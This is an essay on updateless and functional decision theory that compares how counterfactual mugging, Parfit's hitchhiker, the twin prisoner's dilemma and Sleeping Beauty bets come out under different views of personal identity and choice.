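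In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm, S, receives an input containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and has to return an output. The post appeared five months after Nesov's and, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, didn't yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

S compares two outputs for a given input by computing what would follow from returning each. Every program that runs S or a logically equivalent algorithm on that input gets the same output. Wei Dai treats the physical world as a program that contains S. The AI can't be sure which program describes its world, so its designers give it a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might all run.

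With the stakes used here, his program for counterfactual mugging has two branches:

- on heads, subtract $10 if S("heads") = pay;
- on tails, add $1,000,000 if Predict(S, "heads") = pay.

Suppose that the coin has landed heads.

1. S receives the input "heads", so the output it must now choose is S("heads").
2. It searches both branches for anything that depends on that output. The heads branch runs S on "heads" directly. The tails branch contains a prediction of what S would return.
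3. Paying subtracts $10 in the heads branch and, if the predictor is reliable, adds $1,000,000 in the tails branch. Refusing changes neither.
4. Each branch has a weight of 0.5, which the input leaves as it was. Paying is therefore worth $499,995 and refusing $0, so S pays.

An agent that updated would have set the weight of tails to zero after the first step. Wei Dai leaves out this update, which makes no difference in ordinary problems, where nothing in the tails branch depends on S("heads"). In his example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and an AI has to give the probability that the next ball will be red. If the first ball drawn is red, the best output is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates. S still behaves as though it learns, because it can return different outputs for different histories.

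In this first version, S chooses an output only for the input it has received. That can go wrong when it has to coordinate with itself. Imagine two copies of S that see different numbers, 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one presses a left button and the other a right button. They reason alike from similar positions, so both may press left. Wei Dai later revised the theory, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revision. Before considering any input, the algorithm evaluates every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

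EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

Here E is a way the programs might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements *f*. The algorithm finds the best mapping *f* and then looks up the output for its actual input. In the button game, it could choose "left for 1, right for 2". Counterfactual mugging has only one input that matters, so both versions pay.

### Functional decision theory

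Yudkowsky and Soares arrive at a similar chooser by altering CDT. They start from a kind of dependence that isn't causal. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between the displays "subjunctive dependence". If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. They think an accurate prediction depends subjunctively on a person's decision, as the displays depend on their common function.

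In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent supposes that her decision function has a different output and changes everything that depends on it, while keeping the rest of the world fixed. A simplified form of the two rules shows how this differs from CDT. On observing *x*, the agent picks the act *a* that gives the highest value of

CDT: E(U | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)

FDT: E(U | do(output on *x* = *a*))

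where "do" means setting something from outside. A follower of CDT treats *x* as a fact about the world and discards the outcomes it rules out. A follower of FDT uses *x* only to identify which output she is choosing. After heads, she therefore varies her output on "heads" in a model that still gives tails a probability of 0.5. The prediction on tails changes with it, and paying is again worth $499,995.

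Yudkowsky and Soares apply the rule to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Their agent sees the $1,000,000 and still leaves the $1,000 behind. They argue that this is the hitchhiker's problem with the full box in place of the ride to town.

The theories differ mainly in how they represent a problem. Wei Dai's algorithm has preferences about how whole programs run and relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to work out what its output affects. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a diagram that already shows which things depend on the function, and they admit that nobody knows a general method for constructing one. Their formulas select single acts, although they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects policies.

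### Following the rule without being the computation

These theories need not be read as claims about what a person is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that you can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday when you wake. It adds, "You're all your copies at once," which sounds like a claim about identity, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they take no position on what computations are, and their comparison to calculators shows why they don't need one. Calculators in Paris and Tokyo can compute the same sum and still be two machines. Two people can likewise follow the same rule and remain two people, so a closed individualist can accept everything FDT requires about dependence. The rule is also only a small part of anyone who follows it. A predictor might know exactly how a woman reasons about bets without knowing what she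 would draw if handed a pencil. So even if the predictor's calculations include her method of reasoning, they don't necessarily include her.

The practical rule in *SUDT*, a post by a LessWrong writer called Benja, needs only five inputs: the possible worlds with their probabilities, the situations that call for a decision, the acts available in each situation, the outcome of every policy in every world, and a utility for each outcome. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility. The inputs don't include who experiences a situation, or whether anyone does.

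In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) reaches a similar rule by asking what people would have bound themselves to do. In one case he examines, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9.

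Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended standard decision theory by saying that Eve's trouble is only that she can't bind herself. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, with more options, so her success there doesn't excuse the theory's advice here. He proposes judging each strategy by its "cohesive expected utility":

Σ (initial probability of world *w*, given the strategy) × (initial utility of *w*)

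The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation. Meacham stresses that she needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, which distinguishes his rule from resolute choice. She can follow it even if she had never heard of the predictor beforehand. If she initially thinks heads and tails are equally likely, the evidential version of the rule requires her to pay.

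The causal version may not, because it approves only what she could have usefully bound herself to do, and no commitment of hers could have influenced a prediction made before she was born. FDT makes no such exception, because a prediction depends on the function's output no matter when it is made. So commitment-based and computation-based accounts can recommend different choices in the same case.

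Meacham also describes a "global" rule that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and evaluates the strategies in combination. Each agent does her part in the combination that is best by her own utilities. Like the single subject of open individualism, this chooser includes every agent, but Meacham doesn't have to say that the agents are one person or that they care about one another.

Elias Schmied objected that without some claim about what exists, an agent who never bound herself has no reason to act as if she had. Meacham would justify the rule by the choices it recommends, as one justifies any decision theory. Whether that is enough depends on how the rule performs in harder cases.

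### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Suppose that the predictor uses the thousandth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, it asks a woman for $10. If the digit is even, it pays her $1,000,000, provided it predicted that she would pay the $10 if the digit were odd. It makes the prediction before anyone works out the digit. At that point she gives odd and even a probability of 0.5 each, so the policy of paying is worth $499,995 to her. The digit is 9, so the predictor asks her for the $10.

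Once she knows this, she knows that the other outcome was never possible. No quantum branch or distant region of an infinite universe contains a woman who won because the digit was even. Anyone who paid on an ordinary coin toss out of concern for a real winner has no such reason to pay here.

An updateless agent may still pay if she judges her policies by the probabilities of someone who hasn't yet worked out the digit of pi. If she instead adds a false statement to ordinary arithmetic, she can prove anything from it. For example, from 1 + 1 = 3 she can infer that 2 is 3, and in a few more steps that 2 is 4. Relying on her earlier ignorance is safer because she doesn't have to describe a world with a different pi.

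But it is unclear how much mathematics she should pretend not to know. If the predictor had used the first digit of pi, hardly anyone would pay on the ground that the digit might have been even, although someone who had never heard of pi would not know whether it was odd or even. She also cannot pretend to know no mathematics, since she needs some to calculate an expected utility.

### Which starting point counts

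The same question arises for ordinary facts, and Meacham considers three answers. One, which he finds arbitrary, is that "initial" probabilities are the ones a person actually began life with. Two sisters might now have the same beliefs and desires, though one began life certain that coins always land heads. On this answer, that sister should refuse the predictor and the other should pay, because of an early mistake that neither still makes.

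He prefers what he calls "ur-priors", the probabilities a person ought to have with no evidence at all. These would treat the sisters alike, at least if there is only one reasonable set. They help less with pi, because anyone can calculate its digits without evidence. He also suggests using the initial probabilities of an ideal subject, an idea he credits to Dennis Whitcomb. If an ideal subject knows all of mathematics from the start, she never thought that the digit might be even, so she refuses.

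For a fair coin, a defender of updateless choice can reply that the disagreement hardly matters. Paying is the better policy whenever tails has a probability above about one in 100,000, and no sensible starting point favours heads strongly enough to change that. The reply doesn't apply when the predictor uses a digit of pi, because different starting points then support opposite choices. A person could reasonably pay in the coin case and refuse in the pi case.

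### A request and a prize in each outcome

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the symmetrical game described earlier, tests a different part of the proposal. In this game, the predictor asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, and rewards the player if it predicts that they would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in both cases | $999,990 | $999,990 |
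| Pay only on heads | −$10 | $1,000,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $1,000,000 | −$10 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Here the woman who hands over $10 receives the prize herself, in the same outcome, so she doesn't need to average over outcomes or care about anyone who might have won to justify paying. Even someone who counts only actual money will end up with less of it if she never pays, however the coin lands.

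But in the heads column, paying only on tails does even better than always paying. Suppose a woman compares policies after she has seen heads. She picks "pay only on tails" and keeps her $10. If she had seen tails, she would have picked "pay only on heads" and also kept her $10. So she never pays, and she gets $0. The game is named for this structure, in which the woman after heads and the woman after tails each do better by refusing, whatever the other would do, but both do worse if both refuse than if both pay.

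A follower of CDT refuses, since her payment can't cause the prize. A follower of EDT may pay, even though she updates. If she thinks she would answer alike in both cases, paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails, and so that the prize is coming. This case gives people a reason to treat their answers as parts of one policy. It doesn't show that they should count gains in an outcome they know didn't happen, which are the only gains in ordinary counterfactual mugging.

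### Counting an outcome known to be false

Payers say that their policy does better on average, but that average includes the tails outcome, and the dispute is over whether to count that outcome after the coin lands heads.

One answer is that decision theory is advice people work out beforehand. Anyone thinking about counterfactual mugging today is considering a game with two possible results, and the best advice takes both into account. That is a good reason to resolve now to pay in future. The argument is weaker for someone who meets the predictor without warning and must decide whether to hand over $10.

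When people ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones, Meacham asks what they mean by "reasonable". If they mean maximising expected utility by her current probabilities, they have assumed the theory he rejects. If they mean what his rule recommends, then an agent who follows it is already being reasonable by her current lights. So the complaint can't refute his rule by itself. But a refuser could defend her own rule in the same way, which leaves the two sides comparing their rules' verdicts.

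Some of the verdicts are hard to accept. In *SUDT*, the coin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, but it landed heads. The agent must choose between H, after which the predictor will create a benevolent AI, and T, after which it will destroy the world. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have created the AI if it predicted that she would choose T on heads, and destroyed the world if it predicted H. Before the toss, a policy of choosing T gives humanity a 99.9% chance of survival, so Benja recommends it, even though the agent who follows it knows that the coin landed heads and that everyone will die.

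Benja supports the recommendation by claiming that even if nobody ever experiences seeing heads, the computation that would respond to heads exists as a mathematical object, and the predictor's action on tails depends on it. He calls such unexperienced choosers "l-zombies". An agent who sees heads should allow that she might be one, and that her answer might determine what happens to real people on tails. This argument would give her a reason to choose T, but it assumes much more than the practical rule does, and someone certain that she is conscious and real can reject it.

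### Schwarz's criticism

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong and why, as a referee, he didn't recommend publishing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it in its existing form. In one of his cases, a man can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. He will never be blackmailed again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz finds this absurd because the man has already received the threat, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

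A reader relayed a reply much like Benja's, that the man can't assume he is the real victim, because if he would refuse, he is probably only a hypothetical version of himself in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that people who follow it tend to get more of what they want. Schwarz says this depends on how we measure success. Among people who face the same choice, those who follow CDT do better. Those who follow FDT may do better over a lifetime, partly because they face fewer bad choices. In counterfactual mugging, refusers are $10 ahead after heads by the first measure, while payers are an expected $499,995 ahead before the toss by the second. He thinks the first measure is closer to the right test but concedes that he can't prove it.

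Schwarz's case Procreation is meant to challenge the lifetime measure too. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and he leads a worse life than a follower of CDT would. One commenter objected that if every generation depended perfectly on the one before, the first ancestor, with no such father to consider, would have had no children, and nobody would face the problem later. Schwarz replied that he had not assumed perfect dependence.

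Procreation raises a difficulty about who the chooser is. The man supposes a change in a function that his father also followed, so he decides partly as though he were deciding for his father. Schwarz suggests the narrower supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses this," which concerns only one person and isn't mathematically impossible. In counterfactual mugging, this supposition would link the woman's answer to the prediction about her, although she would still have to include tails in her calculation.

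He also worries that FDT's own supposition is impossible, since by the usual standards of proof anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false, and that an agent only needs to answer a narrow question about predictions of her own act. The comparison with conjectures helps while the agent is still unsure what she will do, but it doesn't explain how to evaluate an option once she knows that her function rejects it.

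Schwarz prefers to change what people want. A proud man who would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer can refuse while following CDT, and a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence can stay silent. This works well where there are real people to care about. But when an ordinary coin has landed heads, the woman's $10 helps nobody who exists, so caring more about others would not lead her to pay. She would have to value paying for its own sake.

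### Can a computation be selfish?

Wei Dai questioned his own updateless decision theory in a comment under *SUDT*. Copies of an updateless agent share the original's utility function, so they agree about how much each copy's welfare matters, whereas each copy of an ordinary selfish person cares more about itself. He concluded that the theory is incompatible with selfishness, and said he was no longer sure it handled counterfactual mugging correctly.

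The difficulty comes from the word "my". An updateless agent evaluates every policy with one utility function, which doesn't change when she makes an observation. That function can favour a hospital or a named woman, but not "whoever is now asking", because that description picks out a different individual for each copy. Wei Dai's original post described an AI whose designers write its preferences, so the problem needn't arise there. A comment under the post proposed the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", but people have no designer whose aims they could adopt in place of their own.

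Another commenter on Benja's post showed what selfishness can do to the case for paying. Suppose a woman cares only about what happens in the outcome she actually inhabits. After heads, everything that happens on tails has some fixed value *c* for her, whether or not the predictor awards the prize. Her two policies are then worth

pay: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × *c*

refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × *c*

Refusing is better by $5, even though she has kept the original odds and chosen the best policy. Under the updateless rule, she should pay only if, after heads, she cares about the money on tails.

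Benja answered that a decision theory takes an agent's values as given, so if she has these values, she should refuse. He doubted that people have them. When he imagined being a computation that nobody runs but whose output affects the real world, he still cared what happened there. He also pointed out that if a woman's choice determines whether she exists on tails, *c* appears under one policy but not the other, so her decision depends on a number that ordinary updating never required. He took this as a sign that such values are an artificial way of reproducing the results of updating.

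Wei Dai left open whether to write a person's present concerns into the utility function, return that person's values to some earlier state, or look for a decision theory that has a concept of self. Another reader asked how an AI that can rewrite itself could remain selfish, since its copies would then work against each other. The reply was that copies with conflicting aims might still learn to cooperate, and that an AI might simply value being selfish.

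## Who chooses and who benefits

We can test whether personal identity causes the conflict in counterfactual mugging by using a version in which the person who decides has no personal stake. Suppose the stakes are doses of medicine instead of dollars, and the woman who decides is healthy and knows none of the patients who would receive them. On heads, the predictor asks her to let it destroy 10 doses that a hospital would otherwise give to patients. On tails, it gives the hospital 1,000,000 doses if it predicted that she would agree on heads. A dose does the same good whoever receives it.

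Before the toss, a policy of agreeing is worth an expected 499,995 doses (0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 10), and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, agreeing destroys 10 doses and brings none, so the judgements reverse as they did with money.

When the prize was money, someone who refused could say that the person who would have won it was not her in any sense that mattered. She can't say this here, because she gains nothing either way and the same patients are at risk in both outcomes. The sums are the same whether or not those patients persist through time, and whether or not they are all one subject. She can still object that the coin has landed and nobody will receive the million doses. So changing whose welfare counts cannot by itself remove the conflict.

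One apparent exception is the time-slice that counts later slices in both outcomes at the original odds, and so always prefers to pay. To reason the same way, the woman would have to count what the patients would have received if the coin had landed tails. Since the patients are the same in both outcomes, she would be adding an outcome she knows didn't happen, but no new beneficiaries.

The test also works without a superhuman predictor. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant treat as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who can't see her face but is good at reasoning about her. Suppose Bob states his probability that the card is high, and a charity loses $100 times the square of that probability. If Alice shows every low card, the charity loses nothing when the card is low, but when it is high, Bob infers this because she didn't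 show it, and the charity loses $100. If she never shows a card, the charity loses $25 each time. Never showing the card is the better policy, because the charity loses an average of $25 instead of $50. But once Alice holds a low card, showing it would save the charity $25.

### A conflict that does depend on who is harmed

Some conflicts between earlier and later judgements disappear once it stops mattering who is who. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, imagines Aye, Bea and Cee trapped in three suitcases, two in the path of a runaway trolley and one on a footbridge above. Toppling the third suitcase onto the track would kill the person inside and save the other two. At noon nobody knows who is where, but by one o'clock everyone will have looked out. The lever that topples the suitcase is rusty, so an onlooker who wants to use it has to start pushing at noon and keep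 going until a quarter past one.

Suppose the onlooker thinks it wrong to harm one person to help others unless doing so improves everyone's prospects. At noon, pushing would cut each person's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so she starts. At one o'clock she sees that Aye is on the footbridge. Pushing is now against Aye's interests, so the onlooker stops. Two people die, and Aye is shaken to learn how nearly she was killed, so the outcome is worse than if the onlooker had walked away at noon.

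An onlooker who doesn't mind which of them dies will push whether or not she has learned the names, because one death is better than two. Learning who is where doesn't change how many people she can save. In counterfactual mugging, however, learning that the coin landed heads changes how many doses she can expect the hospital to receive, whoever the patients are.

Kowalczyk argues more generally that identity is often morally unimportant. In one argument, surgeons divide a man's brain, transplant one half on Earth and send the other half to Mars. Many accounts of identity imply that whether the man survives on Earth depends on whether the operation on Mars succeeds. Suppose he had earlier made a sacrifice for the patient on Earth. If it is bad for people to bear burdens without compensation, we might need news from Mars to know whether his sacrifice was bad in this way. Kowalczyk finds this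 implausible and argues that every account of division faces a similar problem.

Kowalczyk also compares identity with mass in Newton's physics. Newton's followers expected mass to equal momentum divided by velocity and to be the same for every observer. According to relativity, no single quantity meets both conditions, but two different quantities each meet one. Kowalczyk thinks that in cases of division, several relations likewise fill part of identity's role equally well. He concludes that nothing morally important can depend on which of them we call identity.

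If he is right, a woman may have as much reason to accept a loss for someone else's larger gain as for her own. But this lets her offset losses only against gains in the same outcome. In another of Kowalczyk's cases, a coin decides which of two people will lose something so that the other can gain more. Suppose the loss is 10 doses and the gain 1,000,000. However the coin lands, the gain exceeds the loss by 999,990 doses, so someone who doesn't mind who gets them will go ahead both before and after the toss. In counterfactual mugging, the loss comes on heads and the gain on tails, so indifference between persons gives her no gain to offset the loss.

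Kowalczyk also defends two principles that can conflict here. The first is that if it is permissible to start a course of action, it should remain permissible to continue it. The second is that whether one may harm some people to help others shouldn't depend on whether one once didn't know who they would be. In the suitcase case, someone who cares only about how many people die can follow both. If we extend the principle about past ignorance to ignorance of how a coin will land, it implies that the woman should refuse after heads, while the principle about continuing implies that she should carry out a plan to agree.

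### Changing the chooser instead

Taylor could accept all of this. In *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, she questions modelling an agent as observing and acting at each step of a linear lifetime. Her doubt concerns who chooses and when, and she doesn't suggest counting anyone else's welfare. The hospital test changes who benefits, but the same woman still decides at the same moment, after the same observation. It therefore counts against developing her suggestion into a view about who benefits, but not into one about who chooses.

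We can test whether it matters who chooses by keeping the medicine and changing the chooser. Suppose that on tails the predictor runs a simulation of the woman seeing heads, and sends the million doses only if the simulated woman agrees. A woman who sees heads is now equally likely to be real or simulated. Agreeing is again worth 499,995 doses on average, and she can agree while following CDT. A selfish simulation had no reason to pay when the prize was money, but here neither woman wants the doses for herself. An updateless woman agrees with or without a simulation.

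The simulation approach and theories such as functional decision theory change who the chooser is in different ways. Cooper and colleagues point out that a woman who might be a simulation can affect either her real choice or the prediction, but not both. In theories such as functional decision theory, a single decision influences both. Only the simulation approach requires her to be unsure whether she is the real woman or the simulation.

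*Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* discusses a puzzle that shows how much can depend on who gets to choose, even without predictors, copies or forgetting. An organiser privately tosses a fair coin and picks deciders at random from ten people, one on heads and nine on tails. If the deciders say "nay", a charity gets $700. If they say "yea", it gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. All ten want the charity to get as much as possible, and they reason alike.

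In advance, "yea" is worth $550 on average, so "nay" is better. But a woman who learns that she is a decider should think tails is 90% likely. She then values "yea" at 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100, or $910, so she wants to say "yea".

One commenter replies that her 90% confidence is a misleading guide to the group's prospects. Once everyone knows whether they are a decider, nine of the ten will guess the coin correctly, but there is a 50% chance that the one who is wrong will be the decider. Another way to see the mistake is that, on tails, nine deciders each take credit for the same donation. If each instead takes credit for a ninth of the extra $300, saying "yea" has an expected gain of 0.9 × $300 ÷ 9 = $30 and an expected loss of 0.1 × $600 = $60. She should therefore say "nay", as the group would have told her to.

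This supports Taylor's suspicion that treating each chooser separately can produce a conflict. But the group can solve the problem by agreeing on a rule, and nobody has to believe that its ten members are one person.

### Keeping the policy and varying the beneficiary

The converse test keeps the chooser updateless and varies whose gains she counts. In the original game for money, she pays if she counts her own gains in both outcomes. If she counts only gains to the time-slice that is deciding, she is indifferent. If she counts only her gains in the outcome she is in, she refuses. If she counts everyone's gains, she pays as long as the prize costs nobody anything.

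In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent can cooperate either because she considers both players' choices together or because she cares about both players' payoffs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes the first point about an updateless agent, which cooperates even though it cares only about its own payoff. With Taylor's payoffs, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who cares about both players' payoffs also cooperates, as an open individualist does with a stranger.

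When there are several copies of a person, it also matters how she counts them. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) shows this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong uses only the coin's ordinary odds, what she cares about and the fact that she will make the same choice at every awakening, without asking how confident she should be in tails.

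Suppose the coupon costs £*x*. On heads she buys one and loses £*x*. On tails she buys two and gains £(1 − *x*) on each. The most she will pay depends on how she combines these gains and losses.

| What Beauty counts | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| The total over all awakenings | 0.5 × 2(1 − *x*) − 0.5 × *x* | £2/3 |
| The average over awakenings | 0.5 × (1 − *x*) − 0.5 × *x* | £1/2 |
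| Herself, by psychological identity | 0.5 × (1 − *x*) − 0.5 × *x* | £1/2 |
| Herself, by physical identity | 0.5 × (1 − *x*) − 0.25 × *x* | £2/3 |

The two selfish rows are easiest to understand in a version where experimenters create either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White on heads, with equal probability, and both on tails. If Beauty identifies herself by her body, she doesn't care what Snow White loses in a world where Beauty was never created, so she counts a loss only a quarter of the time. If she identifies herself psychologically, either woman would count as her on heads, so she counts a loss half the time. On tails, each woman cares only about her own coupon.

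Here a theory of identity changes the decision. An animalist and a psychological theorist can agree about the coin and use the same decision rule, yet at a price of £0.60 only the animalist will buy. Armstrong prefers to reason in the other direction, from what agents care about to a useful concept of identity. He also doubts whether a person can sensibly choose as though she didn't know she exists, which the physical calculation seems to require.

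Armstrong gets the results for totals and averages by assuming that an agent can commit her future selves to a decision. In the version without an earlier Beauty, he also assumes that how the problem came about makes no difference. For selfish agents he needs the further principle that two problems call for the same choice if they offer the same possible combinations of decisions and the same payoffs. He admits that a follower of CDT could object, since the principle treats the women's choices as linked, but he answers that selfish agents would want everyone to follow it.

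Armstrong's full theory also covers agents who aren't identical. He calls a link between their decisions "self-confirming" if the agents will make it true by believing it. For instance, if two people both believe they will choose alike, and this leads both to cooperate, they have chosen alike. An agent who follows his theory accepts such a link with anyone who would do the same, then maximises her expected utility. The theory still needs a fair way to divide the gains when the agents want different things.

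Selfish and altruistic people can accept very different odds on the same bet. In a case Armstrong takes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher bets on whether the universe is small or vast. A small universe would contain one such philosopher, and a vast one would contain a trillion trillion, all making the same bet. A philosopher who cares about the philosophers' total winnings will bet on the vast universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong says that a selfish one will bet only at even odds. By Armstrong's own distinction, though, this is true only of psychological selfishness. A philosopher who cared only about his own body would accept the same extreme odds as the altruist.

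These results also limit what bets can tell us about self-locating beliefs. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows that when Beauty's payout is the sum of her winnings from each awakening, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected payout ex ante, while a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. But if Beauty cares about the average, she isn't trying to maximise that sum. Armstrong similarly objects that the bets Hitchcock and Briggs used to defend thirding assume that Beauty values her other awakenings in a particular way. Conitzer doesn't think his result necessarily settles the matter.

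Adding up the absent-minded driver's payoffs gives the same result as averaging them, because his journey has a single payoff at the end. An updateless driver continues at each exit with probability 2/3, whether he considers the payoff for himself, for all his moments at the exits, or for everyone in the world. Only a driver who cared about nothing beyond the present moment would have no reason to follow this plan.

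### The views side by side

The table gives each view's verdict at the moment of decision and what else the chooser needs to reach that verdict. The verdicts assume an ordinary coin, Taylor's payoffs for the twins and a driver who can randomise. "Follows the plan" means that the driver carries on with probability 2/3.

| View | Counterfactual mugging | Parfit's hitchhiker | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Absent-minded driver |
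|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed individualism | Refuses, if she updates on heads | Refuses, if she judges the payment afresh in town | Defects with CDT, cooperates with EDT | Follows the plan, with CDT and thirding |
| Time-slice rationality | Refuses, if she judges by her present evidence | Refuses, if she judges by her present evidence | Defects with CDT, cooperates with EDT | Follows the plan, with CDT and thirding |
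| Empty individualism | Refuses, if she updates and cares about later subjects | Refuses, if she updates and cares about later subjects | Cooperates, with EDT and concern for later subjects | Follows the plan, with CDT, thirding and concern for where the journey ends |
| Open individualism | Refuses, if she updates and the predictor has no use for $10 | Pays, if the driver needs the $100 more than she does | Cooperates even with CDT, if she adds up both payoffs | Follows the plan, with CDT and thirding |
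| CDT, unsure which instance she is | Pays, if the predictor simulates her and she wants the real woman to win | Pays, if the driver simulates her and she wants the real woman to live | Cooperates, if she might be her twin and wants the same woman to gain either way | Follows the plan, with thirding |
| Updateless choice | Pays, if she still values the tails prize after heads | Pays, if she judges policies from before the driver decides | Cooperates, if one rule produces both choices | Follows the plan, if he cares where the journey ends |

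In the column for counterfactual mugging, only the two views that change the chooser recommend paying, and only if she also cares about the right beneficiary. Parfit's hitchhiker is different because the person she would pay is standing beside her. An open individualist in town may hand over the $100 because the driver needs it more. But if he is richer and has less use for the money, she will prefer to keep it, and a driver who reads faces well will foresee this and leave her in the desert.
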